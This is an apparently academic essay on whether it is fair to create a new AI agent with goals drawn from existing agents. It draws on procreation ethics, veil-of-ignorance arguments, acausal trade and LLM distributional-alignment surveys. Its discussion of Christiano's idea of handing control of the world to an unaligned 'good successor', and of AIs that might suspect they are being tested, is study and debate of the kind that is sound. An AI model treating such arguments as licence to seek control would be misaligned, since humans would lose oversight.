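### When the creator makes a profit

In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995; abstract on PhilArchive), Casal and Williams describe an asymmetry. If having children produces a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, justice need not require others to subsidise the parents. But if having children threatens to produce a public bad, justice may require society to tax the parents. One could defend this asymmetry on the grounds that the others asked for neither the good nor the bad. You don't owe a stranger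 anything for cleaning your windows unasked, but a stranger who breaks them owes you new ones.

An AI's creator may therefore have to compensate the other nine for the land they lose, but can't charge them for benefits they didn't ask for. Any good the AI does them should presumably reduce the compensation, since they can complain only about what they lose overall.

The nine together lose 9/110 of the land (8.2 per cent), and the creator loses another 1/110. A creator who expects to earn more than an eleventh of the land's value from the AI could therefore compensate everyone and come out ahead. If it expects to earn less, any profit depends on the others bearing part of the cost. If the newcomer has the same claims as other agents, the creator also can't count the newcomer's earnings as profit, any more than parents can count their grown children's wages. Compensation in land or money also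 doesn't restore anyone's share of the votes to a tenth.

Children bring benefits as well as costs, and some philosophers think this gives everyone a reason to share the costs. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in this argument but thinks an argument based on what she calls socialised goods is stronger. If every elderly person gets the same pension, for example, other people's children help to support those who had none. Olsaretti suggests that a society that spreads the benefits of children this way may owe it to parents to spread the costs too.

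A creator who keeps the profits from an AI can't use this argument, because the others would be giving up land for something that mostly benefited the creator. If the state taxed the AI's output and paid everyone an income from it, the creator would have a much better case for asking everyone to give up some land.

Even then, the creator couldn't ask for an unlimited amount. Shields (2025) argues that treating children as public goods sets important limits on how much non-parents should pay in total. One natural limit is what it takes to produce the benefit. Suppose an AI with no goals of its own, and no claim to land, could have done the same work. The other nine could then agree to pay part of the electricity bill but refuse to give up any land, because the benefit didn't depend on creating another claimant.

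A newcomer can also make incumbents poorer without taking any of their land. John Stuart Mill, whom Olsaretti quotes, thought that having more than a very small number of children in an overcrowded country was a serious offence against everyone who lived by their labour, because the children would compete for work and push down wages. An AI that worked more cheaply than anyone else would give incumbents the same complaint, even if it owned nothing and whatever its goals were.

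Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, gives parents fewer special duties towards others. They must ensure that their offspring don't disadvantage other people by violating those people's rights or by adversely affecting their rights and duties concerning equality. On this view, a creator would have to avoid goals that would lead the newcomer to steal or kill, but would have no special duty to choose impartially between wild land and farms. The As might dislike a B creator who made another B, but they would have no claim to a draw as long as everyone's equal rights were secure.

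### What a lottery can settle

Suppose two patients need a kidney equally badly, and the surgeon has only one. If the surgeon holds a fair lottery, the loser can't complain of being treated as less important. But the loser can still complain of not getting the kidney they needed, and if another became available the next day, they would still have a claim to it.

This lottery makes sense because both patients have a claim to the kidney and the surgeon can't divide it. Neither condition obviously holds for a newcomer's goals. We don't usually think people have any claim over what somebody else wants. For example, you can't demand a chance that your neighbours' daughter will share your politics.

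The best reason to think that incumbents have a claim is that each gives up 1/110 of the land for the newcomer. If their claim rests on this contribution, incumbents who give up equal amounts should have equal chances of having their goals chosen, and a creator who supplies all the land may choose the goals itself. In between, each incumbent's chance should be proportional to the land it gives up. Suppose an A creator supplies half of the newcomer's eleventh and the other nine incumbents supply the rest equally. The creator's goals should then have a 1/2 chance of being chosen, and each of the others' a 1/18 chance. The newcomer would be an A with probability 1/2 + 6/18, or about 83 per cent, and each type's expected share of the land would stay the same.

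The other condition fails if the creator can build an AI that serves several sets of goals at once, for example one that keeps 70 per cent of its land wild and farms the rest. Incumbents would then have good reason to complain about drawing lots, because the creator could easily have avoided the gamble. The draw is easier to defend if the newcomer has to have a single outlook.

Even people who accept a lottery may disagree about the odds. Suppose seven people are stranded on one rock and three on another, and a boat can reach only one rock before the tide comes in. The crew could go to the seven. They could toss a coin, which gives all ten the same chance of rescue. Or they could draw one of the ten names and go to that person's rock. On average, these methods save 7, 5 and 5.8 people, respectively.

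A population draw is like drawing one person's name to decide which group to rescue. Each person on the rock with seven adds to that group's chances, and the three still have a chance. People who would save the seven outright will object that the crew is letting people drown for the sake of a lottery. The objection is weaker for newcomers' goals, partly because far less is at stake and partly because creators may face the same choice many times. If every creator sided with the majority, every newcomer would be an A and the Bs' share of the population would shrink towards zero.

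### Prospects and results

If we judge a population draw by incumbents' prospects beforehand, those who care only about their type's share of the land and don't mind risk have no complaint. But one type always loses once the draw is made, and the creator knows this in advance, though not which type it will be.

Philosophers disagree about whether to judge by people's prospects or by what actually happens to them. Imagine a factory that makes a valuable medicine by a process in which one of its thousand workers will lose a finger. In one version, everyone knows which worker it will be. In the other, the factory chooses the worker by lot. Someone who judges by prospects will find the second version much easier to justify, since each worker faces a one-in-a-thousand risk and might reasonably accept it for the sake of the medicine. Critics reply that good odds are little comfort to the worker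 who loses the finger. Everyone knew that some worker would be injured, they argue, and not knowing which one didn't make the injury less serious.

If we judge only by results, it is hard to see what choosing the newcomer's goals by a draw achieves, since a draw that picks an A leaves the Bs no better off than if an A creator had copied its own goals. Someone who thinks the draw answers the complaint about favouritism has to care about agents' prospects before the draw, or about the procedure itself.

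But the Bs' prospects depend on when we assess them. Suppose the draw has picked an A and the creator has not yet begun to build the AI. The Bs' prospects are now as bad as if the creator had decided to copy an A from the start, and they might ask for another draw. The obvious reply is that they should have objected before the draw, when they could still have won it. This reply relies on something like an agreement, so it is much stronger if the Bs had a chance to object.

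Judging fairness from an earlier point causes a different problem. If every incumbent once had the same chance of becoming the creator, then even copying the creator's goals into the newcomer counts as fair, because everyone had an equal chance of benefiting. Few people on the losing side would accept this. A creator that got rich by luck and then gave the newcomer its own goals used that luck for its own side, rather than holding a lottery on everyone's behalf.

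A purely self-regarding incumbent has the same complaint on either view, because it will certainly lose land. For outcome-regarding incumbents, the disagreement matters most when the newcomer will control everything. It hardly matters when the creator makes many newcomers and draws each one's goals from the original ten, since the results will almost certainly be close to the prospects.

The complaint about the gamble is also about consent, but we don't need permission for every risk we impose. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because they benefit from roads and most of them impose similar risks on others. Incumbents could accept population draws for the same reason if any of them might one day create an AI. When only one of them can afford to, the other nine bear a risk that they will never be able to impose on others.

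Asking for consent would be fairer, but if everyone had to agree, a single incumbent who cared only about its own land could block the newcomer's creation. Compensation may be more practical. For one newcomer with an ordinary share, making up for the gamble takes much less growth than making up for an incumbent's lost land.

### The newcomer's side

The newcomer may have complaints too. Suppose the draw picks a B. The newcomer will spend its life among seven As who outvote it, and it might say that the creator should have made it an A. The creator could answer that an A would have been somebody else. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a simple version, in which we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or a different person, Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Creating Unhealthy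 seems wrong, yet it doesn't make her worse off, because otherwise she wouldn't have existed.

The creator's answer depends on how it makes the AI. If it draws the goals first and then builds a mind around them, the A and B newcomers are plausibly two different possible agents. If it first makes an agent and then rewrites the agent's goals to match the draw, that agent can object that the creator changed it.

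The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses this difference in a reply to C. S. Lewis. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis worried that a generation with the power to set the values of all later ones would be tyrants unless they followed an objective moral law, treating their descendants as a poultry-keeper treats young birds. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You can divert it towards a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is not like breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain, and it doesn't enslave Bob, because he had no earlier wishes for you to override.

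Lewis also thought that the more one generation settles what the next will want, the less free the next one is. Carlsmith replies that freedom isn't a fixed stock that creators use up. Suppose you create Bob because you know that he will use a certain machine to make joy rather than paperclips. Bob can still think about the choice for as long as he likes, and nobody punishes him for considering paperclips. His choice comes from his own motives and reasoning, which have causes, as everyone's do.

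One reader suggested a narrower worry. Suppose a creator can choose among millions of possible agents and picks Bob *because* he will use the machine to make joy. Bob then can't affect whether it makes joy or paperclips, since he would never have received it if he had preferred paperclips. If the creator had picked him for some other reason, the decision would have been his. A newcomer from a population draw is better off in this respect, since the creator doesn't select it for any decision it will make. From the newcomer's side, this would favour the draw.

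Carlsmith doubts that present-day AI training is much like diverting the boulder. Developers repeatedly adjust a system's internal workings until it behaves as they want, and in the process it might become an agent that doesn't want them to continue. Further training would then be more like altering Alice. If a creator draws a B from the population and spends months training an agent that has come to love wild land, the fairness of the draw can't excuse what the creator is doing to that agent.

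Carlsmith also thinks that shaping future values can be tyrannical even when none of the new agents objects. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies may be delighted, so any complaint would come from the people who had to share the world with them. A population draw would stop the dictator from doing this, unless he and his copies already made up most of the population. But Carlsmith doesn't think that leaving future values to chance or nature is better in principle than choosing them well. Nature has produced harms such as smallpox and parasitic wasps, although not choosing future values does carry less risk of one agent dominating another.

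### Agents who might have existed

Carlsmith says a creator might also go wrong by denying new agents the resources and rights they are owed, even if they are happy to exist overall. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, questioned this in a reply. He argued that creating an agent who is glad to exist has already helped it, compared with not creating it, while countless other possible agents who would also like to exist have received nothing. Giving still more to the agent we created therefore seems unfair to the ones we didn't create.

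But if we also owe something to possible agents, we could spend unlimited resources on creating more of them, and there is no obvious way to divide resources between new agents and existing ones. Dai concluded that while we are this confused, we can't be blamed much for conserving resources and keeping our options open. If we later found that we had owed created agents more, we might be able to compensate them. If handing power to AIs with different values turned out to be a mistake, it would be harder to correct.

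In the ten-agent case, this would let the incumbents give the newcomer less than an eleventh for now, provided it was glad to exist. Vallentyne similarly thinks that the only special duty parents owe their offspring is to ensure that the offspring's lives are likely to be worth living. Offspring could still have the same claims against society as anyone else. Being glad to exist doesn't seem to cancel those claims, just as a father who gives one child a tenth of what the others get can't defend himself by saying that the child is happy to be alive.

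Dai's comparison also assumes that we can be unfair to someone who never exists. Person-affecting views, on which the moral importance of people's welfare depends on when or whether they exist, usually reject this. Many of them start from the claim that existing can't be better for someone than not existing. If it were better, not existing would be worse for that person, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who doesn't exist. On these views, a possible agent who is never created has no complaint, so creating the eleventh agent doesn't oblige anyone to create a twelfth.

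Most of these views treat misery differently. Thornley describes a case in which Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. She seems to act rightly, so many philosophers hold that expecting someone to have a terrible life is a reason not to create them, although expecting them to have a good life is not a reason to create them. A creator who expected a B newcomer to be wretched among seven As would therefore have a reason not to create it.

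Without such a view, possible agents can make heavy demands on incumbents. Suppose an agent's welfare is the square root of its share of the land minus 0.1, so that life stops being worth living below a share of 1 per cent. Under total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, we should stop adding agents at 25, by which time each incumbent has lost more than half of its original welfare. With slightly different numbers, the stopping point could be anywhere, which is much of what worried Dai.

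Person-affecting views protect incumbents to different degrees. Thornley imagines Nicholas, whose welfare is 100 if Vivianne doesn't exist and 99 if she does. On what he calls hard views, it is wrong to create Vivianne at Nicholas's expense, however good her life would be. On soft views, it is permissible if her life would be good enough, but never obligatory. So if the baseline is a world without the newcomer, a self-regarding incumbent who loses part of its garden has a decisive complaint on a hard view, even if the draw was fair. On a soft view, the newcomer's life can justify the loss if it is good enough.

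Suppose a newcomer will be created anyway, and the creator chooses only which one. Thornley calls a view wide if it treats the alternative newcomers as counterparts, as though they were one agent who could fare better or worse. On such a view, we should create Healthy rather than Unhealthy. But suppose a newcomer's welfare depends on how much of the land serves its type. An A would then fare much better than a B, because most of the land is wild land, which serves As. A wide view therefore gives the creator a reason to make an A every time. Adding up the incumbents' satisfaction also favors an A, because most incumbents are As. Narrow views treat the two possible newcomers as separate individuals, so the newcomer's own welfare gives no reason to prefer one and doesn't rule out a random draw.

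Thornley rejects person-affecting views, partly because they have trouble with cases where one person divides into two. A creator could carry out a population draw this way, by copying the chosen incumbent's whole mind. If the copy is a new agent, then on a hard view it was wrong to create it at the other nine's expense. If both resulting agents are the original incumbent, no new agent has arrived, and the benefit to that incumbent can be weighed against the others' losses. Thornley has some sympathy with the idea that such questions have no true answer and that our obligations can't depend on them. It would be strange if the nine agents' complaint about their land depended on whether the copy was a new agent or the same incumbent.

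## Arguments from not knowing who one will be

Existing agents who object to a newcomer know that they were there first. One way to test their objection is to ask whether they would still make it if they didn't know whether they had come first.

The blog post *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) explains why philosophers imagine such ignorance. A moral code might seem justified if even selfish people would sign up to it. But a king gains a lot from oppressing others, and almost nobody can oppress him, so he has no reason to sign. The classic solution is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which everyone has to agree before they know who will be king. The ten landowners are in a position similar to the king's, because they already hold all the land.

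The test is more tempting when a new AI's goals are drawn from those of existing agents. Such an AI wants what some existing agent wants and may differ from that agent mainly in having arrived later, so an existing agent could easily imagine having been the new AI. Few people, by contrast, can seriously imagine having been an AI that wants only paperclips.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser who knows everything about a society, including what each person wants, except which person the chooser is. With an equal chance of being anyone, a rational chooser picks whatever gives the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls this a "thin" veil of ignorance and contrasts it with Rawls's "thick" one. Rawls's parties also don't know their own values or their society's history and wealth, but they know they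 will need rights, opportunities and income whatever they turn out to want. Rawls argues that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only where these help the worst off as much as possible. He calls this limit on inequality the difference principle.

Much of the dispute is about whether the parties may assign probabilities to being each person. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that if the parties give themselves an equal chance of being anyone, they can expect to do better under average utility than under the difference principle. The philosopher Lara Buchak also defends equal chances, but *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* replies that the assumption is untenable for the question Rawls was asking. Buchak's parties would have to know how many people end up in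 each social class under each principle. Harsanyi's veil is easy to apply in the ten-agent case because we made up all the numbers, but a real creator would know much less.

Neither veil clearly supports a population draw. Suppose a newcomer will arrive anyway, every agent cares only about how much land serves its type, and the chooser will be one of the eleven. The average score is 0.603 if the newcomer is an A, 0.537 if it is a B, and 0.583 with a draw. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore make the newcomer an A every time. A chooser who wanted to help the worst off would make it a B every time, because this raises each B's score from 3/11 to 4/11. Rawls, however, measures how well off people are by all-purpose goods such as income. Everyone holds an eleventh of the land in both cases, so on that measure the newcomer's goals make no difference.

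The draw does better when there are many newcomers and each extra piece of land matters less than the last. With logarithmic utility, the original ten's average utility is highest when 70 per cent of the land is wild, which is close to the share that a long series of draws from their goals produces. But if the chooser could also be one of the newcomers, always making As is again the better policy, because nearly everyone would then be an A and like the result.

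Rawls's reason for hiding people's values also counts against the draw. A thin veil takes existing desires as given, so if a segregated society has taught people to be prejudiced, the chooser gives weight to their prejudices. A population draw also takes existing desires as given. If the seven As dislike farms only because an earlier landlord forbade anyone to teach farming, the draw still gives the newcomer a 70 per cent chance of disliking farms.

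### Whether the eleventh agent gets a place

These comparisons assumed that the newcomer would exist. The answer to whether it should be created at all depends on who is behind the veil of ignorance.

Suppose a stock of 1 is shared equally and each agent's utility is the square root of its share. Each agent then has a utility of √(1/10) = 0.316 if there are ten agents and √(1/11) = 0.302 if there are eleven. A chooser who will certainly be one of the agents who exist therefore prefers ten.

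Suppose all eleven agents are now behind the veil, including the one who may never exist, and never existing scores zero. If the eleventh agent is not created, the chooser has a ten-in-eleven chance of getting 0.316 and a one-in-eleven chance of getting zero, for an average of 0.287. If it is created, the chooser gets 0.302 for certain. The chooser therefore favors creation, although the land and the agents are the same as before.

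Both methods have extreme consequences if we keep applying them, as the next table shows.

| Number of agents | Average among those who exist | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 3.16 |
| 11 | 0.302 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

The average is highest when a single agent owns everything. If possible agents who don't exist count as zero, the chooser's prospects depend on the sum, which keeps rising as the shares shrink. Adding more possible agents behind the veil lowers everyone's chance of existing but doesn't change which population is best for the chooser.

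The result depends largely on giving never existing a score of zero. Creating the eleventh agent adds 0.154 to the sum, about half of what an incumbent has, so if never existing scored more than 0.154, the chooser would prefer to stop at ten. In critical-level theories in population ethics, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above a threshold of this sort.

It is unclear whether non-existence can have any score. *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* points out that conventional contract theories, including Rawls's, assume a fixed number of people. In 1978, L. W. Sumner tried to extend the veil of ignorance to possible people, knowing that this meant treating coming into existence as a benefit. On one of the person-affecting principles in Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, extra lives worth living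 don't in themselves make things better. Some people also reject the whole exercise, arguing that nobody was ever waiting to be assigned either the incumbent's life or the newcomer's.

On the other side, Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, holds that creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very significant for that person. One can accept this without assigning a number to non-existence, but the calculation above requires one. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, imagine a planner who compares whole populations before anyone in them has been conceived, so possible people don't have to be asked anything. They show that if the planner's preferences meet three simple conditions, the planner ranks populations by adding up a number for each position people occupy. If the number for each landowner is the square root of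 its share, the planner prefers eleven landowners to ten, but if it is the square root minus 0.2, the planner prefers ten.

### Giving places only to those who exist

One natural solution is to admit only people who actually exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) note in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that giving merely possible people a say also goes against the idea of a contract, since these people would help to choose rules they will never live under. But they show that restricting the meeting to actual people is difficult. If the parties believe that their choice determines who exists, each can reason that nobody at the meeting can choose never to have existed, so anyone whose existence depends on the choice must be absent.

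In the ten-agent case, this means everyone behind the veil knows that they are one of the ten. If they want land for themselves, they vote against the newcomer. In Gustafsson and Mogensen's example, the members of a first generation work out in this way that they are the first, so they save nothing and leave no descendants.

Rawls tried to prevent such results by requiring the parties to choose a principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. The ten landowners were presumably newcomers once, and might want their predecessors to have made room for them. Gustafsson and Mogensen doubt that this test is clear enough. If you are glad to be alive, you may want your predecessors to have done whatever was necessary for you to exist. An agent whose creator made newcomers only on Tuesdays would then have to conclude that justice requires making newcomers only on Tuesdays.

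In their solution, the parties treat their choice of a principle as evidence about which principle their society already follows, instead of thinking that the choice causes society to adopt it. They choose the principle they would be happiest to learn their society follows. Choosing a rule that welcomes newcomers is a sign that there are eleven agents, and any of the parties might be the eleventh, so they can't conclude in advance that they are incumbents.

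People who don't know which agent they will be still have to decide how likely they are to be each one. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, a first generation can keep its resources and have a welfare of 5, or save them and have a welfare of 1. If it saves, there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist, with a welfare of 13. Three ways of working out the odds lead to three different conclusions about saving.

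| How the parties work out their odds | Saving | Not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being in either generation | 7 | 5 |
| Equal chance of each position that could arise | 5 | 5 |
| Even odds on whether the second generation exists, then equal odds among those who do | 4 | 5 |

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the last method, which amounts to maximising the expected average welfare of the people who exist. Following the other methods can lead to a plan that is worse for everyone. In one case, a first generation that gives equal weight to every possible position chooses a plan that gives it a welfare of 1 or 17, depending on chance, when the same people could have had 2 or 18. They reject the better plan because they foresee that they would later abandon it and create a second generation, which would lower the average.

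For the landowners, this means comparing 0.316 with 0.302 and stopping at ten, unless the newcomer increases the stock by at least a tenth. An incumbent who cares only about its own land would set the same condition. Parties behind a veil can therefore agree with the incumbents even when the veil lets them suspect they are the newcomer.

Many philosophers reject average utilitarianism for other reasons. One objection is that it makes whether we should have a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they count towards the average. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that parties who care only about their own ends have no reason to care about this. They concede that the objection may instead apply to deriving justice from such a contract at all.

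### Christiano's case for some successors

The golden rule is a less formal way to imagine oneself in another's position. In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) applies it to possible people's preferences about coming into existence, while acknowledging that relying on such preferences is problematic. He applied the rule to AI in a 2018 post, which *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* later discussed.

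He asked which AIs would be good successors to humanity even if they weren't trying to do what humans want. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He was very unsure how much a good successor could be worth. He said that, if forced to guess, it might recover a quarter of the value lost by building an unaligned AI, but that with more thought his estimate could fall to nothing or rise above 90 per cent.

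Christiano helps people who can't repay him largely because he would want them to help him if their situations were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and an unaligned AI might relate to us much as aliens do. We have the power only because we got here first. He would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as humanity, which in this report's terms is a source draw rather than a population draw.

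To show what a symmetrical case might look like, Christiano described a method of making an AI, which he called implausible. We would simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary until evolution produced a civilisation. When it was slightly less mature than ours, we would show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thought this much better than everyone accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

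A selfish civilisation, however, would keep its own world and take somebody else's too. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and releasing it only if it would have handed over control in our position. If one in ten passes, the project needs about ten times the resources. He also sees a selfish reason to take part, since we can't be sure that we aren't in such a simulation ourselves, with someone outside watching whether we would be generous.

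His test concerns what the successor would have done in our place, and its goals don't determine that. Two As may both want as much wild land as possible, but one would make room for a B newcomer while the other would keep every newcomer out. A B who would have made room for an A passes the test, even though most incumbents dislike what it wants.

If four of the seven As and two of the three Bs would have made room, a population draw that copies the chosen incumbent's whole character produces a newcomer that passes the test six times in ten. If the draw copies only what that incumbent wants for the land, how the newcomer treats others depends on the rest of its design. The creator could restrict the draw to the six generous incumbents, which would lower the chance of an A only slightly, from 70 to 67 per cent. But if none of the As were generous, the restricted draw would always produce a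 B.

Christiano's argument also has less force when the alternative is harmless. His successor is an alternative to risking extinction, whereas the ten landowners could go on as they are. In his swap, each civilisation also gets a world in return for the one it gives up. The landowners get nothing for the hundred-and-tenth share each gives up, unless someone somewhere would have done the same for them.

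### Objections to the swap

One commenter thought that checking for generosity wasn't enough. They argued that if we hand control to a civilisation that will hand it to anyone, we might as well have chosen a successor at random, so we need one that checks its own successors, and checks that they check theirs. Christiano replied that a fairly simple rule would be enough, in which the probability that we release the civilisation equals the probability we assign to it following this same rule.

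The commenter answered that this rule refers to itself, so it needs some work before it means anything definite. This is a real difficulty, because if two civilisations each release the other with the probability that the other would release them, the rule is satisfied whether both always do so or both never do.

They also disagreed about prediction. The commenter argued that we understand alien evolution and societies poorly, and that predicting what a civilisation would do might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The commenter added that running the simulation to the end wouldn't help, because a civilisation can't fully simulate another as large as itself, so control would pass only to smaller ones. Christiano thought that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn a lot by testing the aliens under many conditions, and could even recruit some of them to explain the rest. He also thought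 we could avoid running the aliens' resource-intensive projects by showing them made-up results and watching how they reacted.

This seems optimistic if the aliens might suspect a test. The landowners have an advantage because they already know one another's habits, but they would still have to predict how a machine with a neighbour's character would behave.

Another commenter suspected that the argument was really about shared values. Anyone willing to hand the universe to a simulated civilisation probably hopes that it will want roughly what humans want. The same suspicion applies to the landowners. If the draw makes the newcomer another A, an existing A who welcomes it may just be pleased with the result and mistake that for fairness.

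Wei Dai asked whether the golden rule is about what we value or about how we should choose. If we already care about aliens for their own sake, and also choose as though we might have been them, we may count the same intuition twice. For example, suppose you give a stranger's welfare half as much weight as your own, and the stranger cares only about itself. Behind a veil of ignorance, you have an even chance of being either. Combining the veil with your existing concern gives the stranger's welfare one and a half times the weight of yours, because the stranger's counts fully if you are the stranger and by half if you are yourself, whereas yours counts only if you are yourself.

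Christiano answered that the golden rule comes before any detailed view of values or decision-making, and before we have separated the two. If a theory of decision-making explained the rule's appeal, that appeal would be weaker evidence about what we value. Likewise, if a theory of our values explained it, it would be weaker evidence about how to make decisions. This would remove some of the double counting, and he was willing to accept some of the rest.

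He also didn't think the argument should make anyone less keen on aligned AI. An aligned AI lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible, so he treated a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proved too difficult.

### Insurance that arrives too late

Some arguments for honouring a bargain behind the veil appeal to self-interest. They draw on acausal trade, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry of that name describes as a speculative form of cooperation between agents who can't affect or communicate with each other but can predict each other's decisions. Suppose an A and a B live in valleys that have no contact. The A has a field almost useless to wildlife, and the B has a cliff almost useless for farming. If each can predict that the other will return the favour, the A farms its field, the B leaves its cliff wild, and both get more of what they want.

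A more ambitious version would include agents who don't exist. On this view, before anyone existed, every possible agent would have agreed to look after the others' interests in case it never came to exist itself. If everyone kept this agreement, all agents would pursue the same mixture of every possible agent's goals, and it would hardly matter whose goals a new AI received.

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that agents who already exist have nothing to gain from such an agreement. He compares it with two puzzles, one of which is Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will not also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. An agent that normally takes both boxes would profit from changing itself beforehand into one that takes only the closed box.

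In the other puzzle, counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you, say, $10,000, provided it thinks you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. But if you first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

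Armstrong thinks a sensible agent would make such commitments early, but it can't make one before it exists. He writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because by the agent's first moment the coin that decides whether it exists has already landed in its favour.

In the square-root example, each of the eleven possible agents would have gained, before any of them existed, by swapping a ten-in-eleven chance of 0.316, worth 0.287, for a certain 0.302. They couldn't make that bargain then, because they didn't exist. An incumbent can agree to it today, but it no longer risks getting nothing, so it would be giving up a certain 0.316 for 0.302.

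Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent may be unsure whether it is real or a simulation run to negotiate before the real agent exists. A large network of agents might enforce the bargain, giving even lucky agents a reason to comply. Or all possible worlds might be real, including those in which we never existed, and we might care about what happens in them. He thinks the bargain would then be ordinary acausal trade with agents who exist elsewhere. None of these exceptions obviously applies to ten landowners.

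Armstrong's argument is about profit, so it leaves open whether ignoring the bargain is fair. The king in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* has no selfish reason to give up his throne either, but few people would say that justifies keeping it. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position is meant to help people work out what follows from convictions they already have, not to create new obligations. An incumbent who believes that arriving first earns nobody a larger share may therefore be committed to making room for the newcomer, even at a loss, while one who doesn't believe this can accept Armstrong's argument and keep its land.

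The landowners can still insure against things they actually don't know. Suppose one of them will soon be able to build 90 AIs, each with an equal share of the land, and all ten are equally likely to be that one. If the creator copies its own goals into every AI, type B ends up with 93 per cent of the land if the creator is a B and 3 per cent otherwise. A type B landowner with square-root utility would accept a guaranteed 17 per cent instead of that gamble. If each AI's goals are drawn separately from the original ten, the same landowner would accept no less than nearly 30 per cent. For type A, separate draws raise the equivalent guaranteed share from 59 to 70 per cent. All ten therefore have a selfish reason to agree on separate draws, as long as they do so before they find out who the creator will be.

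## Whether AI systems would be faithful and independent samples

The argument for a population draw depends on two assumptions, that newcomers end up with the goals drawn for them and that each gets a separate draw. Either assumption may be false for AI systems. Most of today's systems are large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to act as helpful assistants.

The closest evidence comes from surveys. Researchers ask a model and a large group of people the same questions, then check whether the model gives each answer as often as the people do.

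### How researchers compare a model with a population

Suppose a survey asks how much of the land should stay wild and records the share of people who answer "all", "most", "some" or "none". To get the model's shares, researchers can ask it the question many times and count its answers, or ask it once to estimate how people would answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) defines the aim as minimizing the distance between P(y|x), the share of people who give answer y to question x, and Q(y|x), the model's share.

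One measure of that distance is total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two sets of shares to match. If 70 per cent of people favour wild land and a model always does, the distance is 0.3. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move along the scale, so moving a tenth of the answers from "all" to "none" adds three times as much to the distance as moving them from "all" to "most". Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and the model that always favours wild land scores 0.17.

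In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, OpinionQA, which has 1,506 questions from a Pew Research Center panel of Americans. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with making Wasserstein distance the main measure. Durmus and colleagues then built GlobalOpinionQA, which adds questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. They used a Jensen–Shannon measure, according to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues named the goal distributional pluralism, which means that a model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. This is close to drawing from a population one question at a time.

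How closely a model matches people depends on which population researchers choose. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an analysis in which models matched people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland most closely, and people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh least closely. For a population draw, researchers should compare the model with the incumbents. If the incumbents were ten Egyptian landowners, a model that answered exactly like a panel of Americans would be a poor sample of them.

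A model's answers can also be a small distance from people's answers while leaving out a minority entirely. Suppose 70 per cent of people want wild land, 25 per cent want farms and 5 per cent want cities. One model's answers split 75, 25 and 0, and another's split 70, 20 and 10. Both have a total variation distance of 0.05, but a draw based on the first model would never pick anyone who wants cities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends separate checks for missing answers and small minorities. It also warns against relying on correlations. If a model answers yes 90 per cent of the time on a question where 60 per cent of people do, and 10 per cent of the time on one where 40 per cent do, its answers could correlate perfectly with the survey even though every share is wrong.

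### How well current models match the spread

Models are much better at describing a population than at answering like its members. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which is still under peer review, tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question, the models received the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents. In one version they had to give the single answer such a person would give, and in the other a probability for every possible answer. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the shares of people who gave each answer, so lower is better.

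| Model | US, single answers | US, probabilities | 63 countries, single answers | 63 countries, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

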